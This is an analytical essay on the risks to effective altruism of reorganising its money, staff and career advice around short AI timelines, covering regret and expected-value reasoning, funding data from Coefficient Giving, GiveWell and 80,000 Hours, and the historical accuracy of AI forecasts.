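# The cost to effective altruism if it reorganises around short AI timelines that prove wrong

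## The charge, and the ideas needed to judge it

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good, and acts on the answer. It took shape about fifteen years ago and spread during the 2010s through universities, philanthropy and online communities. According to Scribner's *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026), the movement's early causes included malaria prevention and the welfare of farm animals. *Find the best ways to help others*, on the movement's website, reports that over 11,000 people have pledged a tenth of their income and that effective giving has helped to save more than 340,000 lives. The movement has no leader, though a nonprofit called the Centre for Effective Altruism runs conferences and supports local groups without directing them.

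Since 2025 several leading EA organisations have put artificial intelligence first, partly because they think it may transform the world within years. One of them is 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers and which described its own change, in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), as "taking a bet". A shift of this kind, of money, staff, advice or attention towards AI because its arrival seems close, is a reorientation. Critics reply that if AI takes longer than expected, poor people, animals and the movement's own institutions will pay for the mistake. (The Trump administration's attacks on EA in September 2026 were about something else. Officials objected that EA-linked groups want AI rules that would slow the United States down.)

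How far the movement has turned towards AI depends partly on whether one looks at emphasis or money. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, says in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that AI safety now gets the most emphasis of any cause, but that global health and development has for many years received much more money. People inside EA also disagree about where it should go. William MacAskill, one of its founders, writes in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025) that some expect the movement to fade away, while others want it to return to "classic" causes such as global health and animal welfare. MacAskill wants it to take on the whole transition to a world with advanced AI, including questions well outside traditional safety research, such as the concentration of human power.

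### How effective altruists compare causes

Cause areas are the broad problems that donors and workers choose between. The movement's page *Frequent questions & honest objections* lists three common ones: global health and development, animal welfare, and global catastrophic risks such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. Some of the interest in catastrophic risks comes from longtermism, the view that helping future generations is among the most important things anyone can do, because far more people may live in the future than have lived so far.

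The usual method is to ask how important a problem is, how neglected, and how tractable, meaning how much difference more effort would make. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Olvera (2026) puts this more plainly, asking how many people something helps, whether anyone else is already working on it, whether it would happen anyway, and whether it works when tested. The answers can point to causes that few donors would think of. In poor farming countries, for instance, swallowing pesticide is a common method of suicide. Sri Lanka's pesticide bans cut suicides by about 70%, and EA funding has helped bring in similar bans.

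Neglect matters because the cheapest opportunities run out. The marginal cost per life saved, which is the cost of saving one more life, rises as donors fund the best opportunities. It is currently a few thousand dollars for some of the charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator.

Analysts can compare malaria with Ebola, which is deadlier but affects far fewer people, by using the disability-adjusted life year, a common unit that counts healthy life lost to illness and early death. There is no agreed unit for comparing a child's malaria, a hen's confinement in a cage and a small cut in the risk of an AI catastrophe. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* acknowledges that very little rigorous research compares interventions across causes, and that nothing equivalent to GiveWell's health estimates spans all three areas. Effective altruists therefore have to rely on a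 good deal of judgement whether they move from malaria nets to AI or stay with nets.

One response is to stick to proven causes, meaning work such as malaria nets, for which trials or long practice provide good evidence. An older essay, *Why I'm skeptical about unproven causes*, argues that people predict the far future badly and, until they improve, should choose interventions whose effects they can predict. Against this, the movement's *Frequent questions & honest objections* warns of a bias towards whatever is easy to measure. Nobody can run a controlled trial on preventing a nuclear war, so for problems like that, effective altruists estimate how large a harm or benefit would be and weight it by how likely it is. AI safety became one of the movement's causes through this kind of reasoning.

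### What an AI timeline is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Forecasters define it differently, so two of them can name different years while expecting much the same events. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord mentions a piece in *Nature* that February arguing that the best existing systems already counted as AGI. Ord would set the bar a bit higher. For planning, he prefers the threshold of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes civilisation, because plans that mature after that point are likely to be severely disrupted. Signs of it would be AI doubling the global rate of technological progress, leaving half of all people permanently unemployable, or being able to take over from humanity if its goals were not the ones its makers intended.

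AI timelines are a person's probabilities for when AGI or transformative AI will arrive. They are best given as a spread over years, because any single year hides most of what the forecaster believes. Take Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the scenario *AI 2027* and a leading figure among those who expect AI soon. Ord reproduces Kokotajlo's forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks:

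- The mode, the single likeliest year, is 2028. Yet Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance that such AI will exist by then.
- The median, the year by which the chance reaches one half, is 2030.
- The 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest tenth and the latest tenth of the probability, runs from 2027 to some time after 2050.

So 2028, 2030 and "somewhere between next year and the second half of the century" are all accurate reports of the same forecast. Cut up by US presidential terms, it gives 28% to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to everything later. A plan that assumed the likeliest of those terms would suit a future to which Kokotajlo gives about one chance in three. (Ord's own median, for transformative AI, is 2038.)

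A short timeline means transformative AI arrives within about five years, and a long timeline means it is more than about fifteen years away. Before ChatGPT, "short" could mean ten to twenty years.

This complicates the idea of a timeline proving wrong. If the AI that Kokotajlo describes arrives in 2045, that will not refute a forecast that gave dates that late a 24% chance. But it will have been bad for any organisation whose plans could succeed only if that AI came before 2030. Ord expects the public to miss this distinction, since most people treat a named year as a deadline and will discredit whoever named it once the year has passed.

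### Regret, and choices that were right anyway

The expected value of a choice is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities when the choice is made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the standard rule, which is to pick the act with the highest expected utility, where utility measures how good an outcome is, not how much money it brings. This is the prevailing theory of rational choice, but a companion entry on its rivals, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), describes four major challenges to it. Two of them, goods that are hard to compare and probabilities that nobody can state precisely, arise immediately in the choice between malaria nets and AI.

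Regret is the value of the choice that would have been best, given the known outcome, minus the value of the choice made. Braun and Muermann (2004), in *The Impact of Regret on the Demand for Insurance*, distinguish it from disappointment, which is the wish that events had gone differently. A householder whose home burns down will be disappointed however much insurance they had. Regret is the thought that they should have bought more cover or, if there was no fire, less.

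A household might buy fire insurance every year and never make a claim. In an example with invented numbers, the premium costs 1 unit of value a year, an uninsured fire costs 1,000, the insurer covers the whole loss, and the chance of a fire is 1 in 200 a year.

| | No fire | Fire | Expected value | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the policy | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Go without | 0 | −1,000 | −5 | 999 |

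In a year without a fire, the household that bought the policy has a regret of 1, because it would have done better to keep the premium. It can expect the same regret in 199 years out of 200. Buying was still right every time, since the average result of going without was five times as bad. (The units here are value and not pounds. In pounds, a typical policy loses money on average, because the insurer has to cover its own costs. It can be worth buying all the same because money means more to people when they have little of it.)

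Some people prefer a different rule, minimax regret, which picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. In the example both rules favour the policy, but they disagree if fires become very rare. If the chance of a fire is 1 in 10,000, going without costs only 0.1 on average, which is less than the premium, so expected value favours going without. Minimax regret still favours the policy, because the figures in the last column have not changed. Braun and Muermann point to this as the rule's weakness, because it limits regret but ignores probabilities, so an unlikely disaster can outweigh a near-certain good result.

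A hedge is a commitment that does well when one's main bet does badly, and insurance is the most familiar example. Some work needs no such hedge because it is timeline-robust, meaning it keeps most of its value whether transformative AI comes soon or late.

People find it hard to judge a decision apart from its result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave twenty students short accounts of decisions and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking on a scale from −3 to 3. In one account, a physician went ahead with a heart bypass that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, with an 8% risk of killing him. When the man lived, the average rating was 0.85. When he died, it was −0.05, although the students had the same facts about the risk in both versions. Across all the matched pairs, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when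 the decision turned out well. The sample was small, and in nearly half of the pairs the students gave both versions the same rating, but the difference was too large to be explained by chance.

Baron and Hershey allow that outcomes can still be evidence about the quality of a decision in two ways. A bad result may reveal something about what the decision-maker knew at the time, and a run of results from similar decisions can show that the probabilities behind them were wrong. So if AI arrives later than forecast, that alone would not show that effective altruists chose badly. A long series of similar forecasts that all erred in the same direction would be stronger evidence.

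### Three different mistakes

Imagine that by 2040 most people in the movement think the turn to AI was an error. They could mean any of three things.

If capable AI comes later than expected, donors could have spent the intervening years funding bed nets or campaigns for caged hens. Some of the AI work will also be out of date, because governments, leading companies and the technology will have changed.

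Short timelines could also prove wrong because capable AI arrives on time but society changes slowly. Inventions still need factories, permits and customers. *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless*, a 2025 essay on the movement's online forum, uses factory farming as an example. AI might find a way to grow meat for a fraction of today's price, but building the infrastructure would probably still take years, and the farms would continue much as before in the meantime. In that case, a forecast could give the right year for AGI and still be far too early about transformative AI.

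AI could also arrive when predicted and change the world, while the AI work that donors funded makes no difference, perhaps because companies ignored the research or because the danger never existed. That loss could be total, but it would not be an error about timelines, since a donor who knew the arrival date in advance could have made the same mistake. In its list of what might change its mind, 80,000 Hours separates news about the likely path of AI from news about whether its own work has any effect.

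Short timelines therefore prove wrong only if AI arrives late or change is slow. This distinction is easy to lose in argument, because a critic who thinks AGI is decades away and one who thinks safety research is futile will often object to the same grant.

### The charge in four premises

Put in full, the case against reorganising around short timelines runs as follows.

1. **Resources have moved.** EA money, staff, career advice and attention have shifted towards AI because of short timelines. Nobody need have cut a health or animal programme for this to be costly. If a charity would otherwise have grown faster, or hired someone who went to work on AI, that forgone growth is part of the bill.
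2. **They moved on contested forecasts.** Well-informed people disagree widely about when transformative AI will come, and the available evidence cannot settle the matter in advance.
3. **Such forecasts have a record of overconfidence.** *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* likens the repeated postponement of AGI to Elon Musk's habit of missing a date and naming a new one. The essay grants that there is nothing wrong with revising a forecast, and asks at what point reasonable revision turns into the same mistake made over and over.
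4. **The costs fall on others and are hard to reverse.** The families who would have received nets did not choose the bet, and neither did the animals. Careers, institutions and public trust can take many years to rebuild.

A defender of the shift can accept much of this. 80,000 Hours accepts that its bet may turn out to be wrong and that its change of focus will leave other causes more neglected. It claims the choice is right "ex ante and in expectation", meaning on the information available now and averaged over the possible outcomes. Critics have to address that average, which includes the regret of having done too little if AI comes soon as well as too much if it comes late.

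## What money, staff and advice have moved to AI

The first premise is that EA's resources have moved towards AI because of short timelines. "Moved" can mean at least four things, and they would not be equally costly if AI came late:

- An absolute cut leaves a cause with less money or fewer people than it had before.
- With a smaller share of a growing total, a cause still grows, though more slowly than AI.
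- Growth forgone is something nobody can observe, because it depends on what donors would have done with the money if they had not spent it on AI.
- A move of talent or attention changes what people work on or hear about, and may never show up in a budget.

### The cut of 2023

Two organisations, GiveWell and Coefficient Giving, move about 80% of the money in effective giving. Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, mostly gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz through their foundation, Good Ventures.

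The clearest absolute cut was to funding for GiveWell's recommendations. Open Philanthropy committed $350 million to them in 2022, then $100 million a year for 2023 to 2025. Over those three years, that is $750 million less than if it had stayed at the 2022 level.

*Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations for the Next Few Years* (Berger and Oehlsen 2023) gives several reasons for the cut in GiveWell funding. The funder's assets had fallen by about a third since the end of 2021. It was finding more good ways to reduce catastrophic risks, and had found health and wellbeing programmes, such as work on air quality in South Asia, that it rated above GiveWell's last few grants. A cut in proportion to the fall in assets would have left about $230 million a year for GiveWell's recommendations. The actual cut was larger, partly because GiveWell has many other donors who would fund its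 best programmes anyway.

AI was therefore part of the story, as one of the catastrophic risks competing for money, but short timelines probably played little part. Alexander Berger, who is now Coefficient Giving's chief executive, recalls in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) having started each of the last few years half expecting AI progress to slow down. Catastrophic risks did not obviously gain at the time either. One reader of *Historical EA funding data* (2025), a compilation of public grant records, worked out from it that between 2022 and 2024 funding fell by 9% for global health, 13% for long-term and existential risks, and 23% for animal welfare. (Those records leave out several smaller funders. With more of them included, total funding was not falling.)

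### Growth since 2025

Moore (2026), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, estimates that the money moved by more than 70 effective giving organisations rose from about $1.2 billion in 2024 to $2 billion in 2025. The share for catastrophic risks, including AI, rose from roughly 20% to 30%. The combined share for all other causes fell from roughly 80% to 70%, but their funding grew from about $960 million to $1.4 billion.

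The shift of money to AI has been mostly Coefficient Giving's decision, since it provided nearly all of the increase in funding for catastrophic risks. Moore estimates that the share of other funders' giving that went to such risks fell from about 20% to 10% while their total giving nearly doubled, so the dollar amount hardly changed.

In 2026 that funder's commitments rose steeply for AI and for health:

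| Coefficient Giving's commitments | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $168 million | $351 million | on track for over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million so far |
| GiveWell's recommendations | $100 million | $100 million | $1 billion (at first $175 million) |

The AI figures in Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) amount to a roughly sixfold rise in two years. The rise was sudden. In March, Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, but in August alone the organisation committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

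From 2025 to 2026, though, the GiveWell commitment grew tenfold while AI safety funding roughly tripled. GiveWell made $418 million of grants in 2025. In *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), it says it expects its 2026 total to approach or exceed $1 billion. Coefficient Giving's largest grant ever is $212 million for malaria bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (Coefficient Giving, 2026). Its largest AI safety grant is $160 million, for a new research organisation called Resolution.

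The increase in health funding may end sooner than the increase in AI funding. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) describes the health money as "a one-off surge", while the AI team aims to keep scaling for as long as it finds good opportunities. If AI safety stayed at $1 billion in 2027 and GiveWell went back to $175 million, AI safety would go from receiving the same amount as GiveWell to receiving almost six times as much.

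The main reason for the surge is that Coefficient Giving expects a lot of new money for global health in the next few years, much of it dependent on volatile assets, and wants charities to be ready for it. Short timelines are a secondary reason. Coefficient Giving argues that if transformative AI goes well, it could make the world so much richer that health aid is needed less, so a donor with a fixed sum for health should spend it sooner. This complicates the critics' first premise, because belief in short timelines brought some health spending forward in 2026, although spending a fixed sum sooner leaves less for later.

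Other causes may still have missed out on growth. Berger writes that Coefficient Giving faces "some zero-sum budget decisions" between its funds, so part of the extra $650 million or more for AI in 2026 could have gone to health or animals. It is unclear how much more GiveWell could have used this year. When the commitment was only $175 million, Coefficient Giving already expected operational limits to keep GiveWell from spending all of it within the year (*Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026*, 2025). GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026) puts giving by other donors at $516 million in 2025. If they give as much in 2026, GiveWell will probably end the year with unspent money. GiveWell has, however, grown from 38 researchers to 79 in two years and lowered its threshold for grants, and it maintains that needs far exceed its funds. Even so, the case that growth was lost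 is stronger for 2023 to 2025, when Coefficient Giving was the one holding back, than for 2026.

### Two accounts of the same grants

Critics give a lower figure than other sources for Coefficient Giving's 2025 spending on global health. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) puts Coefficient Giving's grants that year at roughly $840 million, with nearly $490 million going to long-term and existential risk, overwhelmingly AI safety, and about $150 million to global health and development. Coefficient Giving puts its own total at over $1 billion, and Moore estimates that about 35% of it, or some $350 million, went to global health, more than twice Jacobin's figure.

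They agree about catastrophic risks. Moore's estimate is half of the total, or about $500 million. They disagree about the other half, though much of the disagreement is about labels. Jacobin's two categories leave about $200 million over. Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) describes a broad global health and wellbeing portfolio that includes lead poisoning, air pollution, vaccine and drug research, aid policy, farm animals, and campaigns to build more homes in California. The organisation says it approved over $400 million for this portfolio in 2025. Jacobin's $150 million plus the $200 million left over is $350 million, which is fairly close.

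Jacobin's narrower category is defensible, since a Californian housing campaign is very different from providing malaria nets. But not all spending outside global health went to AI.

Missing records probably explain the rest of the gap. Jacobin took its numbers from the *EA Grants Database*, a website that collects the grants funders have published, and Coefficient Giving publishes some grants late and never publishes others. A reader of *Historical EA funding data* noted that, at one point in 2025, the funder's public list may have lacked half of that year's catastrophic-risk grants. Some of the more than $200 million that Coefficient Giving directed for donors other than Good Ventures may also be missing.

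A breakdown for 2026 will look much less lopsided, because in 2025 GiveWell was still on its reduced allowance of $100 million.

### Farm animals and the other catastrophic risks

Farm animals received about 10% of Coefficient Giving's money in 2025, or roughly $100 million. The organisation says it is "significantly growing" that sum in 2026 but gives no figure. So animal welfare has more money than it had a year ago, and any loss is in how fast its funding grows. Late in 2025 the EA Animal Welfare Fund (2025), which pools donations for animal charities, said it was $11.6 million short of what it hoped to spend in 2026. That shortfall is about 1% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety this year.

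Among catastrophic risks other than AI, pandemic preparation has clearly gained funding, as Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants have risen fivefold since 2024. Groups that work on other dangers seem to have done worse. *Historical EA funding data* found that Coefficient Giving's spending on non-AI risks had stayed about level over five years. A reader objected that this did not match what was happening in the field, saying that ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, "had to massively downsize" and that research centres such as Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had shrunk.

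Both could be right if biosecurity took up most of the money. These groups also could not easily turn to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large backer of such work, since 86% of its 2025 grants went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). A forum comment is weak evidence, but absolute funding cuts are more likely at these small organisations than in global health or animal welfare.

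### What 80,000 Hours stopped doing

The plainest move of attention has been at 80,000 Hours, and the money totals do not capture it. Under the strategy it adopted in 2025, 80,000 Hours does little or no research into careers outside AI and told readers not to expect new articles on subjects unrelated to AGI. It also does less to build the wider EA community. It kept its old articles and podcasts online, with less promotion, and its job board went on listing other roles, but with a higher bar. For people who want advice on other causes it pointed to organisations such as Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers. (Its test for new work is how much it would help AI go well, so a pandemic that AI makes more likely still counts.)

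In July 2026, 80,000 Hours went further, announcing in *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) that it had removed mid-career and senior roles unrelated to transformative AI. It slightly widened its criteria for early-career ones, so the number of those listings did not drop dramatically. It also made links to rival job boards more prominent.

80,000 Hours' focus on AI affects the wider movement because so many people come to EA through the organisation. 80,000 Hours (2025) reported that respondents to the 2024 EA Survey rated it highly influential in getting people involved. By the middle of 2025, people had spent more than twice as many hours on its content as in all of 2024, mostly because of its videos. Many newcomers who might once have read about several causes before choosing one now encounter AI first.

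Other organisations could fill some of the gap. Coefficient Giving's budget for effective giving and careers rose from about $10 million a year to $30 million in 2026, according to Moore, though it is unclear how much will go to careers advice.

### Where people go

There is less evidence about people's jobs than about grants. The 2024 EA Survey, which had about 1,850 respondents, asked what the movement should prioritise. Ballan reports in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* that around 70% rated AI risks a top or near-top priority, and about as many said the same of global health. AI and animal welfare were the only causes whose ratings had risen steadily since the survey first included them. Nuclear security, climate change and mental health had their lowest ratings so far.

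The survey also asked how to divide EA's resources. On average, respondents wanted 35% for longtermist causes, which include AI, 37% for people alive now and 24% for animals. In 2025, about 30% of the money went to AI and other catastrophic risks, 50% to global health and 10% to animal welfare. The two sets of categories do not match exactly, but animal welfare fell furthest below the share respondents wanted. AI and other catastrophic risks got slightly less than respondents wanted, and global health got more. The most engaged respondents wanted more than the average for longtermist causes, at 39%, and for animals. All respondents answered before 80,000 Hours changed its strategy, so the survey does not capture any effect of that change.

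Training programmes provide more evidence about careers. MATS, which prepares researchers for work in AI safety, began as a student side project with five fellows in its first cohort. It now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 fellows each and admits 4–7% of applicants. Coefficient Giving notes that, by MATS's own count, more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. MacAskill observed in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* that AI safety groups are often displacing EA groups on university campuses. Students who join an AI safety group may never hear the case for working on global health or animal welfare.

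Talent has clearly moved towards AI, but it is not known how much of it came from other causes. Many people who go into AI safety are engineers who would never have worked on malaria, and some are drawn by the pay. MacAskill puts starting pay for technical safety research at some employers on the order of $1 million a year, including shares. GiveWell, meanwhile, doubled its research staff during the same boom.

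### How much depends on short timelines

MacAskill's *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* proposes that EA do more about AI, without relying on AGI arriving very soon. It suggests that about 15% of people in the movement, rising to 30% or more, should work mainly on neglected questions about a world with AGI. These include the concentration of power, whether AI systems deserve moral consideration, and who should govern space. In time, perhaps half of EA's public debate would be about the transition to that world.

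MacAskill accepts that this work is less valuable if AGI comes in about three years, and more valuable if it takes longer. The same is true of student groups. A typical member is 20 and needs about three years before they can contribute anything useful to AI safety, so someone who joined in 2025 would start contributing in 2028, which is too late if the earliest AGI forecasts are right. MacAskill says EA should not go "all in", because there is a reasonable chance that nobody builds better-than-human AI within ten years and the movement should be able to cope with that.

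Coefficient Giving also has more than one reason to fund AI work. It names shorter timelines first among its reasons for urgency, but judges most of its AI work worth doing even if timelines are long. Only one of its teams, set up in 2025, plans specifically for AI that arrives within the next few years, and the others hedge across different dates. Its grants for technical AI safety had already risen from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, mainly, it says, because better models had made safety experiments more useful and the field now lacked money and people more than ideas. Those would be reasons to spend more whether AGI was five years away or twenty.

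80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the top problem since 2016, but in 2025 it became less willing to work on anything else. It gave two reasons, both dependent on timing: AGI might arrive sooner than most of its staff had expected five years earlier, and there was limited time to influence it before laws and norms were set.

Believing that AI matters whenever it comes can justify ranking it first, but dropping nearly all research into other careers needs a further reason. For 80,000 Hours, that reason was mostly urgency, which does not seem to depend on expecting AGI by 2030. Early in 2026, 80,000 Hours replaced "AGI by 2030" in its strategy with "AGI within the next decade", explaining that it now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030. Most of that period is too far off to count as a short timeline. The strategy otherwise stayed the same, and within months 80,000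 Hours had narrowed its job board too.

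## Whether the forecasts repeat past overconfidence

Early in 2026, 80,000 Hours moved its expected date for AGI later but kept its strategy. Critics would say that people who predict an imminent upheaval usually do this. Their argument relies partly on the premises that AI timelines are contested and that similar forecasts have a record of overconfidence. Nobody seriously denies that timelines are contested, but the record is harder to judge because people quote dramatic failures for decades and forget the forecasts that were too cautious.

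### The failures that critics cite

In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote in *The Atlantic* that, unless something unforeseeable intervened, one of three things would happen before the end of the century: human life would end, civilisation would fall back into barbarism after a catastrophic loss of population, or a single government would unite the world and control all its major weapons. None of them happened. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Famines that decade killed far fewer people.

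The Ehrlich and Russell cases are weaker evidence about AI than they seem. Ehrlich misjudged how a known trend would continue. Russell may have been right about the danger, since the world could have faced a serious risk of nuclear war for fifty years and avoided it by luck. Neither was predicting when engineers would build something new.

Forecasts about nanotechnology are a closer match to today's short AI timelines. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) reviews the early predictions of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did more than almost anyone to make people worry about AI. In 1999, aged about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010, and expected it to destroy humanity unless someone built a superintelligence first. In 2001 he expected a small team at the institute that later became MIRI, one of the first AI safety organisations,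 to build that superintelligence between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". Fear of nanotechnology was a large part of the reason for founding the institute.

Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked, and later explained that they were the ones that came to mind after reading old papers and mailing lists. One reader objected that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that most people with clean records have made no big claims. Garfinkel replied that originality differs from reliability. Yudkowsky was early in seeing that AI could be dangerous, but that is little help to someone who needs to know whether the chance of disaster is 5% or 99%. Similarly, a person can be right that a technology will matter enormously and still be wrong about the date by decades.

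Muehlhauser (2016) examined AI researchers' record for Open Philanthropy by tracking down famous predictions and reading them in context. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The mathematician I.J. Good's forecasts come closest to the repeated postponement that critics complain of. In 1962 he guessed that an explosion of machine intelligence would come in 1978. By 1970 he had postponed the date by sixteen years, to 1994, give or take ten years.

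*Why I'm skeptical about unproven causes*, the older essay from within the movement, offers a reason to expect such errors. It draws on the psychologist James Shanteau, who found that experts judge well when the thing they study stays fairly constant and they soon learn whether they were right. They judge badly when it keeps changing and feedback never comes. A weather forecaster finds out the next morning. Nobody who has forecast AGI has yet had the chance to learn from being right. (The essay's author, Peter Wildeford, later went to work on AI policy.)

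### Counting the predictions

A handful of quotations cannot show how common overconfidence was. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to measure it using 257 predictions about AI that two researchers had collected from the literature since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, or the year by which they put the chance at 50% if they gave a probability.

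The dates were all over the place, and gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. The most popular answer was that AI was sixteen to twenty-five years away. Of the 62 predictions labelled as coming from experts, 21 fell in that range, as did 13 of the 33 from non-experts. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and those had much the same spread as the rest. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts added nothing and that recent forecasts probably suffered from the same errors as the failed ones. (They also tested a joke about AI researchers, that they always predict AI just in time to save themselves from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's life expectancy, so the joke was unfair.)

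Critics still cite the study, but both conclusions have serious problems.

The comparison between experts and non-experts rests on a misread spreadsheet. As AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains, the column that Armstrong and Sotala took to mean "is this person an expert?" actually recorded whether the prediction rested on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. Ray Kurzweil and I.J. Good were among five people who appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake, and Armstrong then sorted the predictions by what the people did:

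| Who made the prediction | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| People working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

These percentages come from small samples, but the groups clearly differ, and the people who expected AI soonest were the ones trying to build it. They may have known more, but they may also have chosen the work because they were optimistic about it. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* suggests that this makes expert forecasts too early overall. In the same collection, the typical person working on AGI expected AI about two decades sooner than the typical AI researcher did.

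AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out a subtler flaw in the comparison with failed predictions. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, a third of forecasters said AI was ten years away, a third said twenty and a third said thirty. By 2011, all of the ten-year forecasts have failed, along with two-thirds of the twenty-year forecasts and a third of the thirty-year ones. Ten-year forecasts therefore make up half of the known failures, although they were only a third of all forecasts. Short forecasts will always be over-represented among failures because they can be checked first. So if the failed predictions in the real collection looked like all the others, forecasters' habits must have changed over time, which is nearly the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred.

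AI Impacts compared old and new predictions and found that public statements from before 2000 had about the same spread as later ones. But the six from before 1980 were all more optimistic than the typical prediction in the collection, and there was less than a 2% chance of that happening by luck. This supports the usual story that forecasters in the 1960s were overconfident, but gives less support to the idea that every generation has been equally rash.

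### Whether remembered failures are a fair sample

Even in the 1960s, researchers' forecasts varied more than the six public statements that came to represent the field suggest. In 1972 a survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists, all working in or near AI, when machines would match adult human intelligence. Muehlhauser reports that 27% said within twenty years, 32% said twenty to fifty, and 42%, the largest group, said more than fifty. That group has turned out to be right, since fifty years from then was 2022.

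Some of the best-known quotations are also unreliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with average human intelligence would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contained many other mistakes, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Simon did write in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could. But in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs needing flexible manual work or face-to-face contact, so he may not have meant anything like AGI.

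Early dates get into print more often because someone who expects AI in ten years has more reason to write a book about it than someone who expects it in a hundred, and a publisher has more reason to want the book. People who compile predictions can add to this bias. Kurzweil once bet that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and one collection listed this as a prediction but left out the view of Mitch Kapor, who took the other side. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* compares public statements with surveys, where such effects should be weaker, and estimates that the typical public statement is too early by less than a decade.

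AI researchers became somewhat more cautious after about 1973, and Muehlhauser found few experts in the following years who discussed human-level AI as a realistic medium-term prospect. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", programs that did one specialised job for a company. The phrase "AI winter" came from researchers warning one another in 1984 about inflated expectations. Muehlhauser's history supports only one clear wave of belief in imminent AGI before the present, not the three or four that critics sometimes describe.

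The early optimists were still wrong, but nobody has a good estimate of how often long-range forecasts fail. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for one in past forecasting exercises but learned little, partly because many of the forecasts were too vague to judge right or wrong.

### Forecasters who expected too little

Since 2021, researchers have also been able to check forecasts of how AI would score on particular tests within a year or a few years. When these forecasts have been badly wrong, they have mostly underestimated AI progress, whereas the earlier overconfident forecasts overestimated it.

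In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, paid experienced forecasters to predict how well AI models would score on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics contests, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions up to professional level. The best model at the time solved about 7% of MATH. The forecasters expected 52% by 2025, which Steinhardt found startlingly optimistic, but a model reached 50% in mid-2022. *Language models surprised us* reports that they expected MMLU scores to rise from 44% to 57% by June 2022, and the actual score was 68%. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) says that the first year's results fell in the far right tail of what forecasters had thought possible, and that Steinhardt had also expected too little progress, as had the experts Steinhardt talked to.

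A larger exercise, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, had the same problem. It ran in the summer and autumn of 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics, and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests. By the middle of 2025 the institute could check forecasts on 38 of the 172 questions, and *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

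Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, by 2025. Experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. One error of that size could be bad luck, but both groups also underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. The superforecasters were more sceptical about AI than the experts and made larger errors. This matters for the argument over timelines because sceptics often appeal to the judgement of careful generalists over that of enthusiasts.

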